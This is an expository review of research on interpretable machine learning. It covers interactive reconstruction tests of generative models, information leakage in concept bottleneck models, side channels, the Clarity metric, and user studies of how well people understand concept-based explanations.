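Researchers often use automatic coherence scores instead of testing people. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) says that several studies have found that these scores correlate with human judgement. It uses a new word-intrusion study to compare the scores with human judgement on a specialised collection of texts, and also tests whether people can tell topics apart. These tests all concern whether topics make sense to readers. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes coherence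 as a reader's sense that a set of words points to a recognisable category.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that requires people to use all of a model's dimensions together. A generative model turns a short list of numbers into a picture or a curve. Participants see the current picture, a target picture and one slider for each dimension, and move the sliders until the two pictures match closely enough. They can skip a question after trying for a set time.

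Other participants took a more conventional test, in which they saw a picture and said whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. To decide, they used example pictures for each answer or a series of pictures in which only that dimension varied.

To find out which test worked better, the researchers needed models whose readability they already knew. They used one dataset of simple shapes that varied in five properties, including size and rotation, and another of curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. In the "ground-truth" model, each slider controlled exactly one of the five properties. At the other extreme, an ordinary autoencoder compressed each input into five numbers and reconstructed it, but its training did nothing to keep the numbers meaningful. Ninety people took part online, 15 for each version of the task, and each person worked with all the models for their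 dataset.

The table shows the share of pictures rebuilt and the share of single-dimension questions answered correctly by participants who had example pictures for each answer. Guessing on those questions would score about 33 per cent.

| Test | Autoencoder | Ground-truth model |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding shapes | 15% | 75% |
| Rebuilding curves | 34% | 83% |
| Single-dimension questions, shapes | 61% | 75% |
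| Single-dimension questions, curves | 81% | 65% |

Rebuilding distinguished the models clearly on both datasets. A variational autoencoder, which partly separates the properties, came in between, at 51 per cent for shapes and 63 per cent for curves. The single-dimension questions distinguished the models much less clearly, and the autoencoder came out ahead on curves.

Interviews helped to explain why. People answered the single-dimension questions by matching pictures by eye, without working out what the dimension meant. The autoencoder's "high" and "low" examples were sometimes uniform enough to make this easy. In the ground-truth model, a shape rotated almost a full turn looks nearly the same as one hardly rotated, so people could fully understand the rotation dimension and still answer incorrectly.

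People can also rebuild a picture without understanding the model. With the autoencoder, some moved one slider at a time and watched whether the match score rose. One participant said you could hold a conversation while doing this. But the method was slow, whereas people who understood a slider knew which way to move it. Ross and colleagues also considered whether some models were easier simply because they could produce fewer pictures, which left less to search through. That can't explain the results for curves, because people did best with the ground-truth model, which could produce every curve exactly.

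They then tested 105 people on handwritten digits, which have no ground-truth model. With five continuous dimensions or fewer, participants completed 38 per cent of questions with the autoencoder, 40 per cent with the variational autoencoder and 62 per cent with a model trained more strongly to keep its dimensions independent. They did best, at 73 per cent, with a version that had also learned from digit labels and so had one control that selected the digit. This control was the clearest dimension, and it represented a category that people had defined in advance. In a separate study, students working independently labelled it "number", "digit" and "class", but for the version without digit labels they wrote things like "3-5-6".

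The autoencoder reproduced unseen digits more accurately than the model with digit labels (a mean squared error of 15.5 against 20.8), but people found it much harder to use. The results may understate this difference, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed all seven questions. In the ten-dimension versions, they kept 42 per cent of participants for the autoencoder and 88 per cent for the model with digit labels.

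This test needs a model that can generate a picture from its latent space, which an ordinary classifier can't do. Ross and colleagues also doubt that people could cope with 100 dimensions at once, unless only a few mattered at a time, and the bird classifier has 512.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A person may understand every named concept and still lack one that the network uses. Parisini and colleagues give the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who descends into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth on a round Earth. The paper's term for this is "concept frustration".

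To measure it, the researchers train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, then compare the directions that each one finds. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ their similarities to an unlisted feature. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂)

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Greater depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. The measure gives most weight to directions that affect the predictions of a network trained on the task, especially where that network is unsure. In simulations of the flat and round Earth, this weighted measure detected the difference, but ordinary geometric similarity did not.

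Three quantities can easily be frustrated without any logical contradiction. Frustration causes problems when a person or model has only the two known concepts and treats them as always moving in opposite directions. Across 600 artificial datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones than when hidden concepts reinforced them. An opaque network did about equally well in both conditions. A student limited to the listed concepts can therefore be less accurate than its teacher even when the task is no harder.

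Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. In one, models detected sarcastic headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with or without a third concept, sentiment intensity. In the other, models distinguished gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with or without a solid wing pattern. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two in both tasks, but the reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488) in comparisons across ten overlapping splits of the data.

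The researchers also chose these concepts because they already showed the frustrated pattern. The results don't show that the method can find a concept nobody has thought of, or that adding one helps people understand the model. If the method did find one, the concept would first appear as an unnamed direction in the latent space. Someone would then have to work out what it meant, and might have to learn a new concept to do so.

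## Do the concepts in a student mean what their names say?

Engineers building a concept bottleneck model usually choose the concept names first, then train a variable to fit each one. They check the model's concept accuracy, which is the share of its concept predictions that match people's labels. A model can have perfect concept accuracy while its variables carry information unrelated to their names.

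Suppose a model has to tell apart two species of bird that both always have red beaks. The model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for "red beak", and any score above 0.5 counts as "present". Every bird of one species gets 0.9, and every bird of the other gets 0.6. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. Beak colour can't separate the species, but the part of the model that predicts the species can be right every time by using a cutoff of 0.75 on the score.

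This is leakage. In symbols, a score leaks information about the label when

I(ĉ; y | c) > 0

where c is the true value of the concept, ĉ the model's score, y the label, and I the amount that ĉ reveals about y to someone who already knows c. In the example, knowing that the beak is red reveals nothing about the species, and the score reveals everything. The score also fails Marconato and colleagues' test of alignment, because it changes while the beak colour stays the same.

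Leakage also interferes with interventions, in which a person corrects a concept by hand. Suppose a birdwatcher raises the 0.6 to 1 because the beak in the photograph is obviously red, and the model then switches to the wrong species. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that training the label predictor on concept probabilities improves its predictions, but damages the concept predictions and people's ability to intervene on them.

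### Joint, sequential and independent training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) calls the step from input to concept scores g and the step from scores to label f. Engineers can train the two in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. The engineers connect the two afterwards.
- In sequential training, g learns the concepts in the same way, and f then learns to predict the label from g's scores.
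- In joint training, both learn together by minimising L_label + λ · L_concept, where λ sets how much errors on the concepts count.

Joint training encourages leakage because g can reduce the total loss by encoding information about the label in its scores. This is easiest when λ is small. A student's loss can use the teacher's outputs in place of the labels, so training the student to match its teacher also encourages leakage.

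Sequential training removes that incentive because g trains without the labels, but f can still exploit any information in g's scores. In independent training, f trains only on true concept values. If every bird in the training data had a red beak, the red-beak input would always be 1, so f could not learn that 0.9 and 0.6 mean different species.

All three kinds were about as accurate on their tasks as standard networks, which is a large part of the appeal of concept bottleneck models. Two 2021 papers examined where that accuracy comes from.

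### One concept that does the work of ten

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used 36,369 x-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis. Experts had supplied ten clinical concepts, and the researchers trained models that could each use only one. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted severity from the true value of the same concept. If the bottleneck works, each model should do roughly as badly as its oracle.

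The table gives the typical error for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Concept 10 is tied with concept 7 as the least informative of the ten, but the joint model that used only concept 10 was almost as accurate as the one that used all ten. The model must have been passing information about severity through a variable named after something else. The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the oracle. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on λ, for which they used the same value as the original paper.

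They also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for models that identify bird species. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. The researchers suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models, so the maps are weak evidence on their own. The training data is also a reason for doubt, because every photograph of a species had the same concept labels. A model could therefore get "red beak" right by recognising the species that have red beaks, without using the beak's pixels.

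### Leakage without joint training

Training g without the labels isn't enough to prevent leakage, although Margeloiu and colleagues' results might suggest that it is. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of images of handwritten digits, then trained a sequential model to say whether a digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so a model that used only the concepts could do no better than 50 per cent, but the trained model reached 69 per cent.

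A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the model's boundary between 4s and everything else, so it varies even among images that are clearly not 4s. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores roughly preserved the order of the images along the direction in which the pixel data varies most. Position along that direction is enough to predict with 86 per cent accuracy whether a digit is odd or even.

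A student's concepts don't have to mean anything. In one experiment, researchers divided the space of possible images with random planes and treated each plane as a concept that was true on one side and false on the other. They then used either the true-or-false values or a model's scores for them to predict whether each digit, drawn from 0, 1, 6 and 7, was odd or even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from true-or-false values | Accuracy from scores |
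|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly was 99 per cent accurate, so 100 meaningless concepts recovered most of what it could do.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the label when they have the same sign, which happens half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third number and the model can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from the named concepts is 75 per cent. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 per cent when λ was 0.1 or less. Their two named scores each carried information about the missing number. Adding an unnamed variable to hold that information did not help reliably, and the named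 scores still leaked.

Mahinpei and colleagues' remaining example is the most relevant to students that match their teachers. On an artificial dataset, a network without concepts was 99.3 per cent accurate and a sequential concept model 95.9 per cent. The true concept values predicted the label with only 74.5 per cent accuracy, and most of the difference between this and the sequential model's accuracy was leakage. Someone who compared only the two models' accuracies would probably conclude, wrongly, that the concepts account for nearly everything the network does. When the researchers changed the function that produced the scores but kept the same concepts, the sequential model's accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent.

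### Long concept lists and side channels

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so many newer models get their concept scores from CLIP or a similar model. The score for "red beak" measures how well the phrase matches the photograph in CLIP's shared space for text and images. Engineers can then use thousands of concepts without labelling any images.

A long list of concepts can defeat the purpose of the bottleneck. One version of CLIP describes each photograph with 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. With 512 sufficiently different phrases, the scores determine all 512 numbers, just as 512 independent equations determine 512 unknowns. A label predictor that uses every score can therefore recover all the information in those numbers, whatever the phrases mean. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026)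 cites research in which random words worked about as well as concepts chosen by people or language models. About half as many concepts as there are numbers can be enough.

Using fewer concepts per prediction makes leakage harder but doesn't prevent it if the concept labels reveal the answer. De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier method, VLG-CBM, which assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. When they replaced its concepts with random words, it still nearly matched an opaque network at identifying bird species, using only one or two of these words per prediction. This is possible because a variable that is positive for only one species detects that species, whatever the variable is called.

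Some engineers give up on passing everything through the bottleneck and add a side channel, which carries information to the label predictor without going through the concepts. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, for example, convert a trained network by measuring its activations along concept directions. When the concepts are not accurate enough, engineers can add a residual part:

prediction = f(concepts) + r(activations)

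The function r can use everything in the network's latent space, but people can't read r. A person who studies the list of concepts sees only f, even if r determined the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes side channels as a proposed fix for leakage, since the concepts no longer have to carry all the information the task needs.

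In practice, concept accuracy can fall without any drop in task accuracy. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on photographs of celebrities' faces. An ordinary bottleneck was 84.0 per cent accurate on the task and 81.3 per cent on the concepts. A model with a residual side channel reached 84.8 per cent on the task, about the same as an opaque network (84.7), but only 76.8 per cent on the concepts.

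### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how often the concepts a model uses are present in the image. They used bird photographs that people had labeled for 312 properties, such as black wings. Some of their models got concept scores from CLIP, and others from a predictor trained on those labels.

CLIP's scores described the birds only slightly better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. One version of CLIP reached 0.540 and a larger one 0.565, while the trained predictors reached 0.882 and 0.859. Yet models built on CLIP's scores identified the species about as accurately as models built on the trained predictors' scores.

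The design of the models helps to explain this. For each photograph, a learned set of weights determines which concepts are switched on. The weights are applied to CLIP's full description of the photograph and are trained on the species labels, with a penalty for switching on too many concepts. The choice of concepts can therefore carry information about the species even if the chosen names are wrong.

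Panousis and Marcos combine three quantities, each between 0 and 1, into a score they call Clarity. Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts switched off for a photograph, precision (P) is the share of switched-on concepts that are really present, and accuracy (A) is the share of species named correctly. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Here are two of the models that use the larger version of CLIP:

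| | Concepts scored by CLIP | Trained concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Sparsity | 0.837 | 0.966 |
| Precision | 0.153 | 0.538 |

Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, so it stays low if any one of the three is low. It is 3 / (1.195 + 6.536 + 1.202) = 0.34 for the model with CLIP's scores and 3 / (1.035 + 1.859 + 1.290) = 0.72 for the model with trained concepts. An ordinary average would give 0.61 and 0.76, a much smaller gap, because high accuracy and sparsity would make up for poor precision.

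These figures mean that, of the 312 concepts, the more accurate model switches on about 51 per photograph, of which about 8 are correct. The other model switches on about 11, of which about 6 are correct. Picking concepts at random would give a precision of roughly 0.1, so the more accurate model's list is only slightly better than a random one.

The usual measure of concept accuracy misses much of this. Only about a tenth of the concepts apply to any one bird, so a model that marked them all absent would be about 90 per cent accurate. One of the CLIP-based models had a concept accuracy of 88.2 per cent but a precision of only 0.175.

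Even a standard bottleneck with trained concepts can gain accuracy by using concepts that aren't in the image. When Panousis and Marcos counted a concept as present only if its score was above 0.5, concept precision was 0.653 and the model named 61.7 per cent of birds correctly. When they lowered the threshold to 0.0001, nearly every concept counted as present, precision fell to 0.106 and accuracy rose to 81.1 per cent. The extra accuracy came from small differences between the scores of concepts that were mostly absent from the image.

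They also tested two widely used designs. A post-hoc model reached 55.5 per cent accuracy with a precision of 0.109, about what random picking would give. A "label-free" model, which needs no human concept labels, reached 74.1 per cent accuracy with a precision of only 0.0006. Precision so far below random suggests a problem with the measurement as well as the model. For these designs, a concept counted as switched on if its contribution was large in either direction, so a model that correctly used the absence of a red beak as evidence could have been marked wrong.

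Clarity is a proxy measure, and a model can raise its score just by becoming more accurate, without becoming easier to understand. Clarity also requires human labels for every concept in every photograph, which few datasets have. However, Panousis and Marcos did compare it with people's judgements.

### What people trusted

They recruited 50 people online, with no expertise required, and showed each person 30 photographs of birds. Each photograph came with a list of the concepts a model had used, coloured green if they supported its prediction and red if they opposed it. Participants used this list to judge whether the model had named the bird correctly, on a scale from "almost sure it's wrong" (−2) to "almost sure it's right" (+2). Each model's trust score was its average rating.

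The table shows how closely several measures tracked trust across the models.

| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

People trusted models whose concepts were correct, which makes sense because they could check a concept such as "white belly" against the photograph. They didn't trust the more accurate models more, and may have trusted them less, although the negative correlation is not statistically significant.

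The correlations are based on very few models. The study used 800 pairs of photograph and concept list, drawn from 100 photographs, which implies eight models. The models fell into two groups. Those with trained concepts had an average trust score of 0.79, and those with CLIP's scores had −0.03. Any measure that clearly separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust, so the study can't show that Clarity is a better guide to trust than precision alone.

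Trust is also different from understanding, and Panousis and Marcos report average trust, not how often people's judgements were correct. People could trust a model too much if its descriptions were accurate but its predictions were poor. The study does show that people notice when a model's concepts don't match the image, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. In the red-beak example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, and the leak disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Models that used raw scores were highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. Rounding lowered their accuracy to near 50 per cent, the level expected without leakage.

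Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The paper partly restores it with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how often the rounded answer changes. This improved accuracy on data with ambiguous concepts. But rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts still predicted odd or even with 78 per cent accuracy as true-or-false values. They also see a use for the raw scores, because if these predict the label much better than the rounded ones, the list of concepts is probably missing something that an expert can look for.

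Other remedies penalise leakage during training. An ordinary bottleneck learns to predict each concept from its internal variable. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also trains the model to predict the variable from the concept. If some red beaks scored 0.9 and others 0.6, knowing that a beak is red would not be enough to predict its score, so training would push the two scores together. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the total information that passes from the input to the concepts, while preserving what the concepts convey about the label.

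It is unclear how much these penalties reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* claims both less leakage and higher accuracy on three image datasets. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which proposes its own leakage penalty, says earlier attempts to improve concept detection or reduce leakage usually lowered accuracy. If some of a model's accuracy came from leakage, removing the leakage should lower accuracy unless the concepts improve at the same time.

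Colamonaco and colleagues try to show people what a concept means. Their model compares parts of an image with a limited set of stored examples, called prototypes, each with a fixed list of concepts. "Red" then means "looks like one of these pictures", which a person can inspect. The model also rounds its concept values and recomputes each prototype's internal numbers from its picture, so that they can't contain anything the picture doesn't show.

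A person can correct such a model by deleting or relabelling a bad prototype. After the researchers trained one on coloured digits with deliberately faulty concept labels, relabelling the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. More prototypes make the model more accurate but give people more to check. On faces, the design's concept accuracy was 2.8 points lower than an ordinary bottleneck's, and its task accuracy was one point lower. On birds it was as accurate as the ordinary bottleneck, but it treated the whole photograph as a single part. A prototype for "red beak" was therefore a picture of a whole bird, which doesn't show whether the model used the beak.

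De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan developed a method that starts from concepts a network has already learned. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the network's activations, and GPT-4.1, a language model that can also read images, names each one from examples that do and don't activate it. Because a name is only a guess, the researchers train a new concept layer instead of using the features directly. GPT-4.1 marks whether each named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, and the layer learns from those marks. A sparse linear model, trained on the true labels, then predicts the class.

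The researchers limit how many concepts matter to a prediction by requiring the five largest contributions to make up, on average, at least 95 per cent of the total. The table shows accuracy at this setting. The limit is looser than the restriction to five concepts that Engineers Ireland describes.

| Images | Original network | Label-free model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% |
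| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The new method comes much closer to the original network than the label-free model does, but still loses 3 to 7 points. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet. The names can also be wrong. Some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting on the skin around the mole.

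De Santis and colleagues then replaced the bird concepts with random words. When each prediction used three to five concepts, the real concepts gave better accuracy than the random words, so their content contributed something. With ten or more, random words did about as well. Even under tight limits on the number of concepts, models trained on random words were far more accurate than chance. The researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended. People can read the final step from concepts to class, but a neural network still decides which concepts are present.

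## How well do people understand concept-based models?

Even when a model's concepts are named correctly, people can't use them unless they can find them in an image and tell how they affect the prediction. Researchers have tested whether people can find concepts in an image, name them, predict a model's output from them, and make better decisions with them. People are fairly good at naming a concept from its clearest examples, but they miss many concepts when they have to find them in an image. There is only weak evidence that concepts help people predict a model's output or make better decisions.

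### Finding concepts in an image

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked whether people can cope with the number of concepts researchers use in explanations. The original concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112, and some methods for explaining networks use 1,197. Their experiment used a network that recognised types of scene, such as bedrooms. They explained it by fitting a linear model to its predictions, with one weight for each concept, so the explanation was an interpretable student model.

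Researchers recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants marked which concepts were present, and the interface used their answers to compute a score for each of four possible scenes. The participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene. The researchers based the design on HIVE, an earlier framework for testing visual explanations on people.

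| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts found | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people missed more than 40% of those in the photograph. This figure doesn't count concepts they marked as present by mistake.

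For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' marks gave the highest score to the scene the network predicted. The interface did the arithmetic, so this measures how well people recognised the concepts, not whether they understood the weights. The researchers used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the network's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would score 100 per cent. Guessing among the four scenes would score 25 per cent.

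People scored only 3 to 5 points higher with concepts than with example images, and the example images took less time. Individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the groups were about the same size, the difference between any two of them has a standard error of about 7 points, so the study can't show that concepts were better than examples.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of the results of a second task. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's answer, then chose the explanation they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33 per cent), followed by 8 (28 per cent) and 32 (21 per cent). Only 6 per cent chose 64.

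Participants never had to find more than 32 concepts, and their success fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. The results therefore don't show that people begin to fail at 32, and they could equally support a lower limit. The participants also knew little about machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation if it was more often correct.

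Someone could find every concept and still not understand the network. When the researchers explained the same network using two different collections of labelled images, they got different concepts. Predictions of hockey arenas were explained by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one collection, and by playthings and roads with the other. Another explanation attributed predictions of bathrooms to toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. But in a separate test, a model found all five harder to learn than bathrooms, which makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising its fittings.

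### Naming a concept from its examples

Some models learn concepts without names, so people have to work out what each one means. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested this with a model called LCBM in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. On six of seven image datasets, LCBM was either more accurate than an ordinary network or less than 2 percentage points behind it. On the seventh, a bird dataset, LCBM was 60.5 per cent accurate, compared with 68.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

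In their study, 72 people each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL, an earlier model of the same kind. There were three tasks:

- Participants saw five images and picked out the one that did not belong to the concept.
- They saw four images of a concept and chose another image that belonged with them.
- They named the concept behind a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

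People did better with LCBM than with BotCL on all three tasks. LCBM's advantage was as large as 25 percentage points at finding the intruder and 64 points at completing the set. The names people gave its concepts were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a similarity score computed by a language model. These are the largest differences De Santis and colleagues found, so the typical advantage was smaller. They compared LCBM only with BotCL, and the study doesn't show how LCBM's concepts compare with ones that people had defined.

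As with labels for single units, the names came from the strongest examples and may not fit weaker ones. One concept seemed to stand for trucks, but it was also active for a photograph of a turtle. Some concepts stood for a white or dark background, which people can name easily but may not expect a model to use. A neural network also recalculates the weights for every case, as in *ConceptDistil*, so people can't tell from the names alone how much each concept counts.

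Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, tried to make concepts easier to name by using language models in place of human readers during training. Their text classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts for each task. GPT-4o summarises what the passages that most strongly activate a concept have in common. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the summary to mark the relevant words in other texts. The more these marks differ from the words that activate the concept, the larger the penalty in training.

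In an intruder test of ECO-Concept's concepts, with four texts per question, participants were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. ECO-Concept scored higher than three other methods on all seven datasets. However, only three people judged each question, so a score for 20 concepts is based on about 60 answers. On two of the datasets, ECO-Concept's lead over the next best method was equivalent to a single answer.

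Other participants rated how far they agreed with the language models' summaries and markings, and their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. This somewhat supports using the language models in training. But agreeing with a summary is easier than finding the pattern without one, so these ratings don't show that people would have understood the concepts on their own.

ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as an opaque classifier on every dataset, even though 3 to 8 of its 20 concepts, depending on the dataset, had no clear meaning by the paper's own measure.

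### Predicting the output

Unlike most researchers, Sun and colleagues also tested whether concepts help people predict a model's output. They chose 20 beer reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, and 20 news articles, which it sorted into four subjects. The 24 participants first classified the texts without explanations, then saw one method's explanations and predicted the model's outputs.

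| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

These gains are much larger than most of those in Hase and Bansal's experiment, probably because Sun and colleagues showed people an explanation of the same text whose classification they had to predict. The explanation included how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, so a participant could often see which class had the most support and answer with that. Hase and Bansal left explanations out of their test cases to prevent this. The gains are good evidence that people could read the explanations, but they don't show that anyone had learned how the model would treat a new text.

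The comparison between methods is also close. If each score is again based on 60 answers, ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on beer reviews and two on news. People's average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.52 to 4.45 on the reviews and rising from 4.44 to 4.55 on the news.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants identified the network's prediction only about 64 per cent of the time, which seems to conflict with these results. But ECO-Concept had already marked the concepts in the text, whereas Ramaswamy's participants had to find them in a photograph, and their mistakes led them to the wrong class. Together, the studies suggest that people can follow a short sum of concepts when they are given the values. In ordinary use, though, a model that displays its concept values usually displays its prediction too, so people don't need to work it out. It would be more useful to know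 whether the display helps them notice a wrong prediction.

### Making decisions with a concept bottleneck model

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people concept bottleneck models as advisers on two tasks. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed its diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Moving a concept's slider updated the model's diagnosis. One of two groups also saw saliency maps.

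The clinicians were right 78.3 per cent of the time, and the model alone was right on 70 per cent of the same photographs. All the clinicians had the model's advice, so the study can't show whether the advice helped. The group with saliency maps was right more often (81.7 per cent against 75.0), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Clinicians who moved sliders did about as well as those who didn't (78.6 per cent against 78.0).

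In the second study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first without advice. In the others, a model suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Its concepts, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, described the cards on the table. The researchers counted a move as right if it was best according to a strategy guide, so luck in the draw made no difference.

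Half the participants had an accurate model, and half had a worse one that the researchers had trained on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens. Within each half, people received no explanation, the concepts, the concepts with sliders, or the concepts with sliders and saliency maps, or 13 people per combination. The table shows how often participants chose the best move.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
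|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Saliency maps as well, sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Saliency maps as well, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). Letting players change the concepts with sliders did not clearly help further. Of the 52 players who had sliders, only 23 used them, and those 23 were not significantly more accurate than the 29 who didn't (p = 0.195) or the players without sliders (p = 0.27).

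With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't. But players chose whether to use the sliders, and those who knew blackjack well may have been more likely both to spot a misread card and to play the right move anyway.

The result for concepts is also fragile. Furby and colleagues report ten p-values for agreement and accuracy across the two studies. Five are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but all five are between 0.03 and 0.05 and come from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double these values, putting all five above the threshold even before correcting for ten comparisons. This experiment is therefore not strong evidence that concepts help lay players, though they may well do so.

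### Agreement and trust

Furby and colleagues also measured how often people's answers agreed with the model's, and treated agreement as a sign of trust. Blackjack players agreed with the model 86.7 per cent of the time when they used the sliders and 77.1 per cent when they didn't. Clinicians agreed with it less often on images where they moved a slider (78.1 per cent) than on the rest (81.8 per cent).

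The measure makes these figures hard to interpret. An answer counted as agreement if it matched the model's first prediction or one it produced after a slider moved, so using the sliders gave people more chances to agree. On the images where clinicians used sliders, they agreed with the first prediction 65.6 per cent of the time and with the final prediction equally often. The paper's discussion describes the difference between 65.6 and the combined figure of 78.1 per cent as an increase in trust of almost 13 per cent. In blackjack, agreement did rise from the first prediction to the last, but by less, from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent.

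Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped clinicians avoid trusting the model too much, because on images where clinicians used them, agreement with the model's first prediction was closer to its 70 per cent accuracy. It seems at least as likely that clinicians used the sliders when they already thought the model was wrong, in which case the sliders did not cause the lower agreement.

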